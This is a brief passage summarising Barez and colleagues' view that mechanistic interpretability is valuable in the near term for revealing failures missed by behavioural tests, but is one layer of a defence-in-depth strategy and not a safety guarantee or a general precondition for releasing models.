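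Barez and colleagues still expect mechanistic interpretability to be indispensable in the near term, because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. They do not think developers should generally have to understand a model completely before releasing it, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses. They see mechanistic interpretability as part of a "defence-in-depth" strategy, in which several independent safeguards can catch one another's failures, but not as a guarantee of safety on its own.
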